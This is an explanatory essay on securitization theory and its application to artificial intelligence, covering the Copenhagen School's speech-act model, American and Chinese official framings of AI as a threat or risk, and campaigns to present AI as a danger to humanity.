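# Securitization theory and riskification applied to artificial intelligence

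## What is securitization theory?

Securitization theory describes how people come to treat an issue as a threat to survival and so accept measures they would otherwise refuse. It belongs to international relations, the academic study of politics between states. The Danish political scientist Ole Wæver set out the idea in a 1989 working paper, then developed it into a full framework with Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde in 1998. The group and its framework are usually called the Copenhagen School because the three were colleagues at a peace research institute in Copenhagen. Researchers have used the theory mainly to study migration, religion, the environment and disease. Since about 2021, some have also applied it to arguments over whether artificial intelligence threatens nations or humanity as a whole.

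Securitization theory has a much larger following in Europe than in the United States. *Securitization Theory*, a textbook chapter by Baele and Thomson, reports that the European journal *Security Dialogue* has published over seventy articles on securitization since 1995. In the same period, the American journal *Security Studies* published three, and *International Security* published none.

The theory grew out of a dispute at the end of the Cold War. Traditionalists wanted security studies to stay focused on military force, while their opponents wanted to add poverty, pollution, migration and other problems. Wæver thought both camps wrongly assumed that security exists before anyone talks about it and that more of it is always better. If "security" covered every harm, it would mean little more than whatever is politically desirable. Wæver asked instead what happens when somebody calls something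 a security issue.

### Words that do things

Securitization theory draws on an idea from the philosophy of language. In 1955, the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin gave lectures at Harvard, later published as *How to Do Things with Words* (Austin, 1962), on sentences that look like statements of fact but aren't. His examples include "I name this ship the *Queen Elizabeth*," said while smashing a bottle against the hull, and "I bet you sixpence it will rain tomorrow." Saying these words in the right setting names the ship or makes the bet. The speaker isn't reporting anything, and the sentence is neither true nor false. Austin called such utterances performatives.

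Performative utterances can still fail. Naming a ship requires the speaker to have been appointed to name it, and a bet requires someone to accept it. But sincerity isn't required, so someone who promises without intending to keep the promise has still promised, though in bad faith. Austin thought this view was morally right as well as accurate, because if promising were a private mental act, any cheat could escape a promise by claiming not to have meant it. Likewise, when a minister cynically declares an emergency, the country is still in a state of emergency.

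Austin then distinguished three things that a speaker does at once. Suppose a farmer tells a walker that the bull in the next field is dangerous. Saying something meaningful about the bull is the locutionary act. In saying it, the farmer warns the walker, which is the illocutionary act. By saying it, the farmer may frighten the walker into taking the road, which is the perlocutionary act. The distinction has something like canonical status in later work, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Langshaw Austin* (2012).

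The important difference for securitization theory is where the effects come from. *Securitization as a context-changing speech act* (Vuori, 2025) describes illocutionary effects as conventional and perlocutionary effects as natural. Shared rules of language make the farmer's words count as a warning, whatever the walker feels about them, but no rule can make the walker afraid.

### The Copenhagen School's model

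Wæver (1995), in *Securitization and Desecuritization*, treated "security" as a performative, meaning that saying the word is itself an act. By saying it, a state's representative moves a development into a special category and claims a right to use any means needed to block it. In the 1989 paper, Wæver had called this partly a threat and partly a kind of promise, since a government that speaks this way stakes more on the outcome.

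Wæver explained the force of this category by reference to war. War tests whether a state can continue to exist as a sovereign unit, and if it fails, its other policies cease to matter. The threat therefore takes priority over everything else, and the logical response is to use all available forces. Wæver argued that the same structure could appear outside military conflict, wherever someone could plausibly describe a challenge as deciding whether the state survives.

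Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde (1998) built the general model of securitization in *Security*. They presented security as a particular type of politics that can arise in military, political, economic, societal or environmental affairs. The model has a set of roles and a sequence of steps.

The securitizing actor is the person or body that declares something to be under existential threat. This is usually someone with authority, such as a minister, a government or a military leadership, though lobbyists and pressure groups can also try. The thing under threat is the referent object, and it must have a claim to survive that others regard as legitimate. It is most often the state, but it can also be a national identity, an industry, an ecosystem or, in what the school later called macrosecuritization, humanity itself. An existential threat is one to the referent object's survival as the kind of thing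 it is, so what counts as one depends on the object, such as a threat to sovereignty for a state or to identity for a society.

The audience is whoever the actor has to convince. Wæver later wrote that the audience depends on the political system and the issue, though people tend to picture the whole citizenry. It may instead be a parliament, a ruling party or a body of experts. The actor asks the audience to consent to extraordinary measures, meaning actions that break or suspend the rules that normally bind those in power. The standard examples are war, emergency powers and the suspension of civil rights.

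The 1998 book uses the term "facilitating conditions" for circumstances that make consent more likely. One kind is internal to the speech, which has to follow the recognizable form of a security claim by presenting an existential threat and demanding urgent action. The other kind is social and mainly concerns the speaker's position, so a president may win consent with the same words that fail when a passer-by says them.

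The last role, the functional actor, is the vaguest. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde defined functional actors as those who significantly influence security decisions without being either the referent object or the actor who speaks for it. Their examples include arms manufacturers and polluting industries. Floyd (2020), in *Securitisation and the function of functional actors*, found that nearly everything these actors do in the book already belongs to some other role. Buzan told Floyd by email that the three had pulled the term out of the air. Floyd makes the term more useful by reserving it for those who endorse or oppose a securitization on behalf of other people, as a human rights group might.

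A speaker who presents an issue as an existential threat makes a securitizing move, but the issue is securitized only if the audience accepts it. *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998) gives two different tests for whether securitization has succeeded. One passage requires an existential threat, emergency action, and effects on relations between the parties caused by someone breaking free of the rules. Another requires only that the claim gain enough resonance to make emergency measures possible to justify. The second test is much weaker, since a government might win permission to use such measures and never use them. Researchers who apply the first test will therefore find fewer securitizations in the same evidence.

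The model also places issues on a range from non-political to politicized to securitized. Governments leave non-political issues alone. Politicized issues are part of ordinary public policy, so officials allocate money to them and parties argue over them within the normal rules. Once an issue is securitized, those rules no longer apply. An issue can move in either direction over time, and its place has little to do with how many people it kills. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) gives the example of road deaths, which far outnumber deaths from terrorism each year. Most societies accept road deaths as a fact of life, but since September 2001 governments have treated deaths from terrorism as grounds for mass surveillance and war.

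### An example: France in March 2020

Baele and Thomson call the Covid-19 pandemic close to a textbook case of securitization. In March 2020 President Emmanuel Macron told the French that their country was at war. He acknowledged that the decisions that followed had no precedent in peacetime, and justified them by the need to protect citizens and national cohesion.

Macron was the securitizing actor and the speech was the securitizing move. The nation and its citizens were the referent objects, and the virus was the existential threat. Both kinds of facilitating condition were present. The speech used the vocabulary of war, which people recognize as a claim to special powers, and Macron held the office of president. The audience was the French public. Lockdown was the extraordinary measure, since no French government would ordinarily confine healthy people to their homes. Politicians in various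 countries who demanded more parliamentary scrutiny or fewer restrictions were functional actors in Floyd's sense, at least when they objected on behalf of others.

The securitizing move succeeded by the strict test, because the measures came into force. It is harder to tell how many citizens accepted that the situation was a war and how many simply obeyed a rule that the police enforced. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde allowed for this when they wrote that any political order rests on coercion as well as consent, but that makes "acceptance" harder to observe.

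Sweden faced the same virus but largely avoided the language of war and appealed to individual responsibility instead, so the disease alone did not determine the form of the response. Securitization theory does not settle whether a danger is real, though readers new to it often take such comparisons to mean that the danger was imaginary. The virus killed people whatever Macron called it. *'Securitization' revisited* (Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, 2016) opens its survey of the field with the case of President George W. Bush, who brought a majority of Americans to accept that Saddam Hussein held weapons of mass destruction ready for use. After the invasion of 2003, inspectors found no such stocks. An analyst would describe the Iraqi and French cases in the same terms, and would need other evidence, from virologists or weapons inspectors, to tell which alarm was true.

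### Why Wæver preferred desecuritization

Desecuritization means moving an issue out of emergency treatment and back into ordinary political bargaining. Wæver generally favoured it and summed up the programme as "less security, more politics".

Part of the reason was that if an issue becomes a security problem when elites declare it one, people in power can always use the label to take control of an issue that troubles them. Wæver was thinking of the communist governments of Eastern Europe, which regarded almost any contact between their societies and the West as potentially destabilizing and used the word "security" to justify suppressing it. Western politicians who openly attacked these governments gave them an excuse to do so. During the détente of the 1970s, the West German chancellor Willy Brandt instead accepted the existing order, hoping that its rulers would feel less threatened and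 relax their control.

Wæver thought that this policy helped create the conditions for 1989 but did not itself cause the regimes to fall. They fell when the speech act stopped working. In earlier crises a new leader had called for order and the elite had obeyed, but in 1989 nobody at the centre wanted to make that call. This explanation is incomplete because it leaves open why the elites lost confidence in that particular year, and Wæver admits that speech act analysts failed to foresee the collapse.

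Another reason was that security thinking suits some problems badly. Wæver's main example was the environment, which campaigners in the 1980s had begun to call a security issue in the hope of urgent action. A security problem normally involves an opponent who acts deliberately, whereas pollution is mostly an unintended result of ordinary activity. Calling it a security issue encourages a centralized state response, often a military one, and leads people to look for the culprit abroad when they are contributing to the damage at home. Buzan preferred to make producers and consumers include environmental costs in their accounts, which is slower and less dramatic than an emergency response but probably closer to the cause of the problem.

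Politicians keep appealing to fear because it works. Harry Truman's administration won money for Greece and Türkiye, and then for the Marshall Plan, by warning of a global communist threat (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The same warning contributed to the Red Scare, which ruined lives across the country and reached members of Truman's own administration. Studies of HIV/AIDS that Baele and Thomson review similarly suggest that treating the epidemic as a security matter brought it more attention and money, but also shifted the response towards military and intelligence organizations with the power to override patients' civil liberties.

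Wæver preferred ordinary politics to emergency politics, other things being equal, and later scholars have tested the limits of that preference. Some argue that climate change is grave enough to warrant emergency politics. Floyd has proposed moral criteria for when securitization is justified. There may also be a third option, governing an issue through long-term precaution, which Olaf Corry calls riskification. Wæver's case is strongest where the people who declare the emergency also gain from it and nobody can check them, and weaker where ordinary politics has failed to act for decades.

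### Does the speech or the setting decide?

Critics of the 1998 book found an inconsistency in it. Wæver had called securitization an illocutionary act, one performed in the speaking itself. But the book makes securitization depend on convincing an audience, and convincing people is Austin's own example of a perlocutionary act. *WMD WMD WMD securitisation through ritualised incantation of ambiguous phrases*, an article on the phrase "weapons of mass destruction", makes this criticism. Stritzel (2007) concluded that the theory had two separate centres of gravity, the performative utterance and the social process around it, and that the Copenhagen School had put too much weight on the utterance.

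The sociological reading treats securitization as a social process. Its best-known advocate, Thierry Balzacq, describes securitization as a strategic practice whose success depends on the circumstances of the moment, what the audience already fears and believes, and the power of both speaker and audience. McDonald, in *Securitization and the Construction of Security*, added that the original framework covers only dominant speakers and the moment when they intervene, so it misses slower ways in which an issue acquires its meaning. Didier Bigo focuses even less on speeches and finds security in the daily work of police and intelligence professionals.

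Britain's decision to join the invasion of Iraq in 2003 gives this reading some support. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka cite research by Paul Roe showing that Tony Blair failed to win over the public but won Parliament's agreement. A theory with a single "audience" cannot describe that result. Roe therefore separates moral support, which the public withheld, from the formal mandate, which Parliament granted and which the policy needed to go ahead.

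Vuori defends the older view, known as the philosophical reading, by sharpening it. He relies on the American philosopher John Searle, who argued that social facts take the form "X counts as Y in context C". For example, a printed slip of paper counts as money in a given economy, so people can do things with it that they could not do with other paper. For Vuori, a securitization gives an issue the status of a security matter, which carries new rights, duties and authorizations. A government is now allowed to do what it was previously forbidden to do, and citizens may owe obedience that they did not owe before. These changes are illocutionary and differ in kind from any alarm the speech arouses.

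In deterrence, a state can threaten by convention, but whether its enemy backs down depends on the enemy's own calculations. Some forms of securitization, by contrast, take effect by convention. The clearest is a declaration of war, which changes the legal position once the competent body has made it, even if half the country is unmoved. Most securitizations lack such an exact procedure and build up over many statements, so it is harder to say when the rights have changed.

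Vuori has two further reasons for resisting the sociological reading. If context produces securitization, then nobody is responsible for it, and a leader who warns of danger is just another effect of circumstances. And if every case depends on its own history and culture, researchers cannot compare cases. Vuori still thinks context matters. The setting helps determine which act a speaker has performed, and each act, even a failed one, changes the setting for the next. If a leader's alarm turns out to be insincere, for example, audiences may assume the next one is too.

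The two readings are closer than their labels suggest. Vuori concedes that the new rights work only when others recognize them, so the audience still matters. The philosophical reading drops the requirement that this audience feel persuaded or afraid. It also lets Vuori divide audiences much as Roe does, between those that lend moral support and those that can change what a government may do. On this view, Parliament's vote changed what the British government was allowed to do in 2003, and the public's hostility did not reverse that change. Floyd goes further and denies that a securitizing speech needs anyone's acceptance to be valid. During the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 and 2015, many residents of the affected areas strongly opposed the emergency response, even though it was meant to protect them. In Floyd's view, a state's duty of care can require it to override such objections.

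The choice of reading also affects what counts as evidence. Vuori distinguishes a securitization that meets the conventions of the act from one that achieves its purpose, and rejects a change in behaviour as the test of either. Georgios Karyotis and colleagues, whom Vuori cites, grade outcomes on a scale from overwhelming failure through precarious, conflicted and durable success to overwhelming success, which suits politics better than a yes-or-no test. An analyst can identify the illocutionary force of a speech from the speech itself, the conventions that govern it and the speaker's office. Identifying its perlocutionary effects requires polls, votes, budgets or other evidence of how listeners responded. A study that examines only official texts can therefore establish that a government claimed special rights over an issue, but not that anybody believed the claim.

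## Who has presented AI as a security threat, in the United States and in China?

Most research on AI and securitization looks for securitizing moves in official reports, orders and speeches. In the United States, the clearest such move has come from a commission that Congress created to study AI and national security, and in China from the central government. Both bodies have mainly warned about losing ground to the other country, and the Chinese government has also treated AI itself as a danger to the Communist Party's rule.

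### Threat language and risk language in American texts

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, analysed twenty-five American "speech acts", meaning documents and statements from people or bodies with some public authority. Their sources were government departments and advisory bodies, scientific organizations, think tanks, and two news outlets, CNN and *The New York Times*. They tagged passages with thirty codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "regulation", taking the first codes from securitization theory and adding more after an initial reading. They then counted how often each code appeared and which appeared together, and read the passages behind the most significant overlaps.

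Twenty-three of the twenty-five texts studied presented AI as a security matter, using threat language, risk language or both. Threat language names an opponent, stresses urgency and favours military or other exceptional responses. Risk language describes conditions that could lead to harm, often with no clear opponent, and favours monitoring and regulation. One of the two texts that used neither was a 2024 statement by US Secretary of State Antony Blinken on AI and sustainable development, which treated AI as an ordinary policy matter.

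The contrast is sharpest between a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence and President Biden's executive order of October 2023. Congress set up the commission in 2018 to advise it and the president. The order required developers of the largest models to report their test results to the government. Militarization accounts for 10.67% of all codings in the commission's report and 1.60% in the order, while regulation accounts for 3.34% in the report and 20.32% in the order. "Risk" alone makes up 42.24% of the order's codings. The commission's report refers to China 696 times.

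Across all twenty-five texts, regulation occurs together with risk 66 times and with threat 7 times. These counts exaggerate the difference, because the texts contain about three times as many codings for risk as for threat. The percentages below correct for this by dividing each count by the total for the term at the head of the column.

| | Together with "risk" (1,135 codings) | Together with "threat" (383) | Together with "adversary" (255) |
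|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 66 (5.8%) | 7 (1.8%) | 1 (0.4%) |
| Militarization | 27 (2.4%) | 11 (2.9%) | 18 (7.1%) |
| Security | 145 (12.8%) | 90 (23.5%) | 25 (9.8%) |

On this measure, regulation is still about three times as likely to appear with "risk" as with "threat". Militarization appears with both words at nearly the same rate, and its rate is markedly higher only with "adversary". Naming an opponent therefore seems to distinguish the military passages better than the word "threat" does.

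### How reliable are the counts?

The comparison between the commission and the executive order uses shares within each document, so the difference in their length has little effect. The totals for the whole collection are not adjusted for length, so long government reports dominate them, while the shortest text is a single sentence. The commission's 696 references to China outnumber the codings for "control" in all twenty-five texts together (659). The totals therefore describe a few long government documents better than they describe American debate.

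It is also unclear which of the commission's reports Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded. They cite the interim report of November 2019, which has about a hundred pages, so 696 references would average about seven per page. The final report of March 2021 has more than 700 pages, so the average would be about one per page, which is more plausible. The date matters for explaining the commission's language, because Donald Trump was president in November 2019 and Joe Biden was president in March 2021.

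The article reports no test of whether two people coding the same passages separately would agree on which express a threat and which a risk. The distinction is not obvious. For example, the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement contains the phrase "risk of extinction", but the article classes it as threat language, partly because the statement mentions AI alongside nuclear war.

A bigger problem is that the codes reflect a document's subject as well as its argument. By the militarization measure, the text that most strongly presents AI as a threat, among those the article describes, is a 2020 Congressional Research Service briefing on AI and national security. Its share is 43.7%, four times the commission's. But the service writes neutral background papers for members of Congress, and a paper that explains what armies do with AI will mention armies often without asking anyone to accept emergency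 measures. Similarly, an order that tells agencies what to regulate will mention regulation often.

The choice of documents also limits the findings. Government texts qualified only if they explicitly discussed AI in connection with national security, technological risks or emerging threats, so the results can show what kinds of security language American officials use, but not how much of American AI policy uses such language.

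### The commission as a securitizing actor

Even with these limits, the commission fits the Copenhagen School's description of a securitizing actor well. It had official standing, and its small audience, Congress and the president, could grant the money and legal powers it asked for. It also named China as an opponent, and in 2021 it recommended that the United States use "choke points" in the semiconductor supply chain to hold back Chinese progress. The main example is advanced chips, which developers need to train large AI models and few companies can make.

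*Defense Dossier* (2024), published by the American Foreign Policy Council (AFPC), a Washington think tank, traces the Biden administration's export controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024 directly to this advice. The timing is consistent with that claim but doesn't show that the commission caused the controls. The US government had already restricted chip sales to the Chinese company Huawei before the final report came out, so the commission may have given a broader rationale to a policy officials were already moving towards.

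Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells offer two explanations for why some American bodies describe AI as a threat and others as a risk. The first is the bodies' mandates. Defence and security bodies look for adversaries because that is their job, while civilian departments treat new problems as administrative matters. The second is who was president, since most of the threat-based documents date from Trump's first term and most of the risk-based ones from Biden's. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells call the evidence for this second explanation inconclusive.

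Mandate is the better explanation, though it is nearly true by definition, since a commission on national security has to write about national security. The administration hypothesis has several exceptions. Trump's order of February 2019 included a plan to protect America's advantage in AI, but his order of December 2020 on AI in federal agencies mostly used the language of risk. Under Biden, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, another body that advises Congress, proposed a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at all kinds of mental work. If the coded report was the one from March 2021, the article's main example of threat language also appeared under Biden. Trump's second term would provide a better test, but the texts all date from before it began.

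Most of these American bodies presented China, rather than AI itself, as the threat, and AI as the prize or the weapon. They wanted to protect the country's security and, very often, its lead. Some of the scientific organizations in the study instead described AI as a danger to humanity, though Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* focused on national security.

The national version was familiar well before the commission finished its work. *對抗或對話* ("Confrontation or Dialogue"; 杜, 2019), an article published in Taiwan, applies securitization theory to American warnings about Chinese AI. The warnings were that China was acquiring foreign technology to strengthen its economy and defence industry, and that other countries' security would suffer as a result. Their audience included America's allies, whose help Washington wanted in resisting China. A study that looks only for a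 domestic audience would miss the allies.

American officials still used much the same argument in 2026. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) describes officials and lawmakers who feared that China would use powerful AI for surveillance, cyber operations and military decisions. David Sacks, who had been the White House's senior adviser on AI, estimated the American lead at only six to nine months. Others replied that good benchmark scores did not prove that China had solved its shortage of computing power. Estimating a lead isn't a securitizing move by itself, because it doesn't involve claiming a threat to survival or asking for exceptional action.

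### The Chinese government's appeal

In *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, Zeng (2021) examines the Chinese government's official statements on AI and argues that the central government is securitizing AI to mobilize local governments, companies, intellectuals and the general public. Long-standing anxiety about technological backwardness, the Party's worries about its hold on power and the growing rivalry with the United States make this appeal easier.

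Zeng expanded the argument in a 2022 book, *Artificial Intelligence with Chinese Characteristics*. In a review of the same title, Creemers explains that the appeal draws on the "century of humiliation", the period before 1949 in which foreign powers repeatedly defeated China and took control of parts of it. Chinese schoolchildren learn this history as a lesson about weakness, so officials can present a gap in AI as the beginning of another defeat.

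Zeng also thinks the strategy may backfire. It helps the government persuade people at home, but it could make Chinese AI more inward-looking and nationalistic, which would harm the industry. According to Creemers, Zeng's book adds that the United States and its allies, which had once put trade first, responded by treating their relationship with China as a security matter. This gave investors, entrepreneurs and skilled workers more reason to avoid Chinese AI.

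Another reviewer, Forsyth, in *Book Review*, finds a contradiction in the book. Zeng describes Chinese AI policy as decentralized and driven mostly by economic goals, with local governments and companies carrying out much of it. But Forsyth understands securitization as the act of a unified national government, and so concludes that the theory fits poorly with the rest of the book.

China's decentralization is a weaker objection than it seems, because the Copenhagen School does not require a unified state. Decentralization helps explain why the central government would use security language, since if Beijing could simply command every province and company, it would have little reason to persuade them. Forsyth's argument about motives is stronger. If economic growth was the main goal, security may have been a way to win support for an industrial policy.

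There is some evidence that China's government made a securitizing move on AI between 2017 and early 2020 without completing a securitization, by the stricter of the Copenhagen School's two tests. Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) calls this period the "Go-Go Era" of Chinese AI, with state planning, heavy investment and very little regulation. In 2017 China accounted for 48% of the world's equity investment in AI. Subsidies and industrial parks are normal tools of Chinese economic policy, so the government asked for greater effort but for little that broke the usual rules.

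### Who is the audience when nobody votes?

The Copenhagen School developed securitization theory with European politics in mind, where a parliament or an electorate can refuse what a government asks. China's central government does not need to win a competitive election and can punish people who object, so it is not obvious whose acceptance it needs, or why it would make a case at all.

In *Illocutionary Logic and Strands of Securitisation* (2008), Vuori extended securitization theory to non-democratic states by asking what a security claim is meant to achieve. A speaker may want to put an issue on the agenda, justify a future action, justify a past one, deter an opponent or tighten control. Each purpose needs a different audience. In the later book *Chinese Macrosecuritization*, Vuori defines the audience as those who can provide what the speaker seeks through that kind of claim.

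Applying this definition to Zeng's four groups makes the Chinese case much clearer. None of them can vote down the AI policy, but the government needs their effort to carry it out, and each can withhold it. Local officials control land, subsidies and much of the spending. Companies decide what to build and whom to hire, researchers can work on other problems or move abroad, and the public supplies data, customers and students.

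Vuori also argues that the Chinese political system no longer depends on people believing the official ideology, only on their complying with it well enough not to endanger the official version of the truth. This lowers the standard for acceptance, but researchers still have difficulty telling belief from obedience, as with the French lockdown. For example, a mayor who builds an AI park may fear American dominance, or may just want a subsidy or a promotion.

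*China's AI Development Trajectory* (Bartley, 2025) cites research by Khanal and colleagues, which found that Chinese local governments pursued the economic potential of AI at the expense of Beijing's concern with security, defence and global competition. In the terms of securitization theory, an essential audience adopted the policy enthusiastically but largely ignored the security argument for it. A survey of local AI plans would show only the adoption, and so would count the policy as a success for the central government.

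The Chinese government has reasons to present issues as security threats. Vuori describes the Chinese state as a tangle of vertical and horizontal lines of authority, in which officials often cannot tell whose orders come first. Calling something a matter of national security helps to settle that question. A government that takes coercive security measures without justifying them may also lose trust or support. In 2014, Xi Jinping set out a "holistic" concept of national security that covered eleven areas, including science and technology. Political security, which in practice means the Party's rule, came first. AI could therefore be treated as a security issue under an existing category, without any single dramatic speech.

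Chinese experts also presented AI as a security threat. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* examines 140 Chinese academic articles, published between 1988 and 2022, whose titles contain the words for "intelligent" and "military". The writers were mainly military officers, defence engineers, policy analysts and academics. They showed little interest in the subject until 2015 and 2016, when two events convinced many of them that China was falling behind. One was the Pentagon's "Third Offset" strategy, which many of them understood as a plan to use AI to preserve America's military advantage. The other was the victory of Google DeepMind's AlphaGo over a champion at the board game Go.

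Some articles by Chinese intellectuals are almost textbook securitizing moves. Wang Li, of a state-owned defence electronics company, wrote that backward countries fall under the control of others and that China urgently needed to catch up. Hu Xiaofeng, of the army's National Defence University, warned that a country that falls behind in AI may never recover, because it may not have time to do so in a war. Hu's article appeared in 2016, a year before the State Council published the national AI plan, so at least some of the alarm passed from intellectuals to the government. Zeng treats intellectuals as an audience for the central government, but here they were also speakers trying to win the state's support.

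The sample favours enthusiasts because people who write about military AI usually think it matters. Public articles also don't reveal what military leaders say in private. Two dissenters in the sample, Li Hao and Du Yanbo, warned in 2022 that rushing AI into the armed forces based on vague expectations could cause confusion and do more harm than good.

### ChatGPT and the security of the regime

Fear of falling behind gives China a reason to develop more AI, but ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, also raised fears about the technology itself. *ChatGPT as a security threat* (Zeng, 2025) argues that the chatbot's success made Chinese leaders anxious about ideological and regime security as well as about losing the technological competition. A chatbot generates its own answers to political questions, and a foreign company had trained this one on text that Chinese censors did not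 control.

The Chinese government responded to the two fears by regulating generative AI to preserve stability at home and supporting Chinese developers to avoid depending on foreign models. The Chinese company DeepSeek then produced a model good enough to alarm Americans, and the race intensified. Zeng describes this as a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to feel safer make another feel less safe, and both end up worse off.

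Chinese scholars also combined the two concerns. *A Reshaped World?*, an article by researchers at Huaqiao University, argues that leadership in AI will help decide the global distribution of power because it affects productivity, technical standards and the control of information. Control of information matters most for the comparison with the United States, because a government that regards it as part of its own security can see a threat in a chatbot that works as its makers intended.

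### When did China securitize AI?

Scholars disagree about when securitization took place in China, mainly because they use the word differently. *Artificial Intelligence and Authority* (2026) places all Chinese technology policy since 2012 in a period of "comprehensive securitization". Zeng's 2021 article describes a trend that was still under way. Bartley puts the decisive shift after 2022, when Beijing realized that leaving AI development largely to local initiative was not achieving its aims.

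Bartley's article, a short commentary without a dataset, proposes that China combines features of a unified state and a collection of competing local interests. Local governments keep their freedom in sectors driven mainly by growth and market incentives. When the Party classifies a technology as strategically vital, as it has with advanced chips and AI, it takes central control and requires companies, research institutes and local officials to comply. American export restrictions encouraged this centralization because decentralized development had relied on access to foreign parts. In July 2025, Xi publicly criticized local governments for reckless investment in strategic industries.

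Bartley's evidence is weaker on the details. Bartley cites a July 2021 plan for data centres as evidence of the shift since 2022. Bartley also claims that American export bans led Beijing to tighten control, but the source cited is Zeng's 2021 article, which came out more than a year before the chip controls of October 2022. Finally, Bartley suggests that securitization is proving effective, yet reports that China was only about 30% self-sufficient in semiconductors in 2024, against a target of 70% for 2025.

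Bartley uses "securitisation" to mean greater central government control. Such control may result from securitization, but it can also have other causes, such as the waste and duplicated investment that Xi complained about. Securitization in the Copenhagen School's sense would also require a claimed threat and an audience that accepted the claim. Zeng's work comes closer to showing that such a claim was made, but there is little evidence that an audience accepted it.

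### How alike are the two cases?

American and Chinese speakers have each treated the other country's success as proof of danger. Many American politicians and commentators have said that China is winning or has already won, while Chinese military writers have admired American AI and written mostly about catching up. These descriptions can't both be right, but they serve the same purpose, because speakers who want money or new powers gain little by saying their country is comfortably ahead. In both countries, the important listeners were people who controlled resources, such as members of Congress in the United States and provincial officials in China.

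The American and Chinese speakers differ most clearly in what they want to protect. The American commission wanted to protect the country and its technological lead, and Congress could reject its advice. In China, political security comes first, so the survival of the nation is hard to separate from the survival of the Party's rule. This makes the content of AI systems a security matter, which it rarely is in American documents.

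Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, found a similar difference in policy texts from 2023 to 2025. They built networks of words that occur near one another. In the American network, the best-connected word is "risk", and the most influential terms are areas such as education, employment and finance. In the Chinese network, the best-connected word is *anquan*, which means both "safety" and "security", and the most influential terms concern generated content and its labelling. *Anquan* is most closely tied to "stability", while "safety" in the American texts is most closely tied to "robustness" and "reliability".

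Some of these links rest on very little text. Guo and Zhang used a sliding window of fifteen words or set phrases, so a single use of a word should appear in about fifteen windows. "Robustness" and "reliability" each appear in exactly fifteen windows of the American texts, which suggests that each occurs once. "Stability" appears in 135 windows of the Chinese texts, or about nine times. *Anquan* means both "safety" and "security", which also inflates its importance. Vuori notes that Chinese speakers use it for seatbelts and hard hats as well as for the Ministry of State Security.

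Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells do not independently confirm the finding about risk, because their main example of risk language, Biden's 2023 executive order, is also among the American texts behind that finding. The Chinese concern with generated content is better supported, because it appears across several of the network's leading terms and agrees with Zeng's account of the reaction to ChatGPT.

Published texts probably make China look more united on AI than it is. In the United States, a commission and a president can describe AI in different terms, and researchers can measure the difference. Chinese ministries and provinces also have conflicting interests, but they have strong reasons to repeat the central government's wording in public. Their disagreements are more likely to show in what they fund and build. For example, local governments adopted the national AI plan and used it to pursue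 economic growth.

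## Is it the nation or humanity that AI is said to threaten?

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence and the Chinese government each warned of a danger to its own country, mostly from the other. Others, largely scientists, campaigners and the heads of AI companies, have warned that AI could destroy humanity. The two warnings have different referent objects, and this affects what listeners think they should do. People who want to protect the nation try to stay ahead of the rival state they see as the threat, while those who want to protect humanity see the technology itself as the threat and a race to build it as part of the danger.

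### Why nations are easier to defend

The Copenhagen School expected claims about threats to the nation to succeed more often than claims about threats to humanity. Its theory concentrated on the "middle level" of world politics, where states and other organized groups treat one another as friends or enemies. Individuals are below that level, and the international system, including humanity, is above it. *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (Buzan and Wæver, 2009) recalls two reasons for expecting most securitization at the middle level. Organized groups can easily present each other as threats, and speakers who want to protect individuals or all of humanity have trouble finding an audience.

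A rival state has an army and intentions of its own, and a security dilemma can keep two governments afraid of each other for decades. Humanity has no outside rival to keep it afraid in this way. It also has no parliament, and nobody has the authority to order emergency measures for all of humanity as Macron could order a lockdown in France.

Buzan and Wæver nevertheless thought that the school had paid too little attention to securitization on the largest scale, and developed the idea of macrosecuritization to describe it. The Cold War is the standard example. Each superpower claimed to defend a way of life that would be good for everyone, and governments around the world treated their local conflicts as part of the larger one. Macrosecuritization can also be based on a physical danger that all people share, such as nuclear war or global warming. The Cold War version lasted about forty years,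 but it had a powerful state on each side, and each had the other as an enemy. Campaigners who warn of a shared physical danger usually have neither a powerful state behind them nor an enemy to oppose.

### Why do campaigns to protect humanity fail?

Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, tried to explain why such campaigns so rarely move governments. In *Existential security*, Sears (2020) proposed a security policy with humankind as its referent object, aimed at human-made threats that could end civilization or the species. Sears thought treating these threats as matters of national security could make them worse. For example, a nuclear arsenal may make its owner feel safer while increasing the danger to everyone. Sears wanted states to rely instead on mutual restraint and resilience, and to plan over generations. The proposal mainly changes what states protect, since they would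 still do much of the protecting alongside global institutions.

Sears defended a doctoral thesis on the same problem in October 2022 (Lecavalier 2023), though later writers often date it to 2023. The thesis covers ten attempts to securitize a threat on behalf of humanity. The attempts over nuclear proliferation, biological weapons, the ozone hole and nuclear winter succeeded at least in part. Those over international control of atomic energy, a ban on nuclear weapons, global warming, the climate emergency, biodiversity loss and AI failed.

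Sears used "macrosecuritization failure" for cases in which someone with a reasonable claim to be heard presents an issue as an existential threat to humanity and proposes extraordinary action to survive it, but states do not respond strongly enough to reduce or remove the danger. This standard for success is stricter than either of the tests in the 1998 book. Governments could accept the warning and take exceptional measures, and the campaign would still have failed if the danger remained.

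In his thesis abstract, reprinted in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, Sears identified agreement or rivalry between the great powers as the main influence on whether a campaign succeeds. No world government can speak for humanity or act to protect it, so the great powers decide the outcome between them. In a separate paper, Sears defined a great power as a state able to destroy humanity, and found three: the United States, Russia and China.

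Within each great power, some speakers present the issue as a threat to humanity and others as a contest the nation must not lose. Which version prevails depends on how stable the international balance of power is, how much influence each group of speakers has at home, and what the country's leaders believe about the threat. Macrosecuritization fails when leaders fear a rival more than the shared danger.

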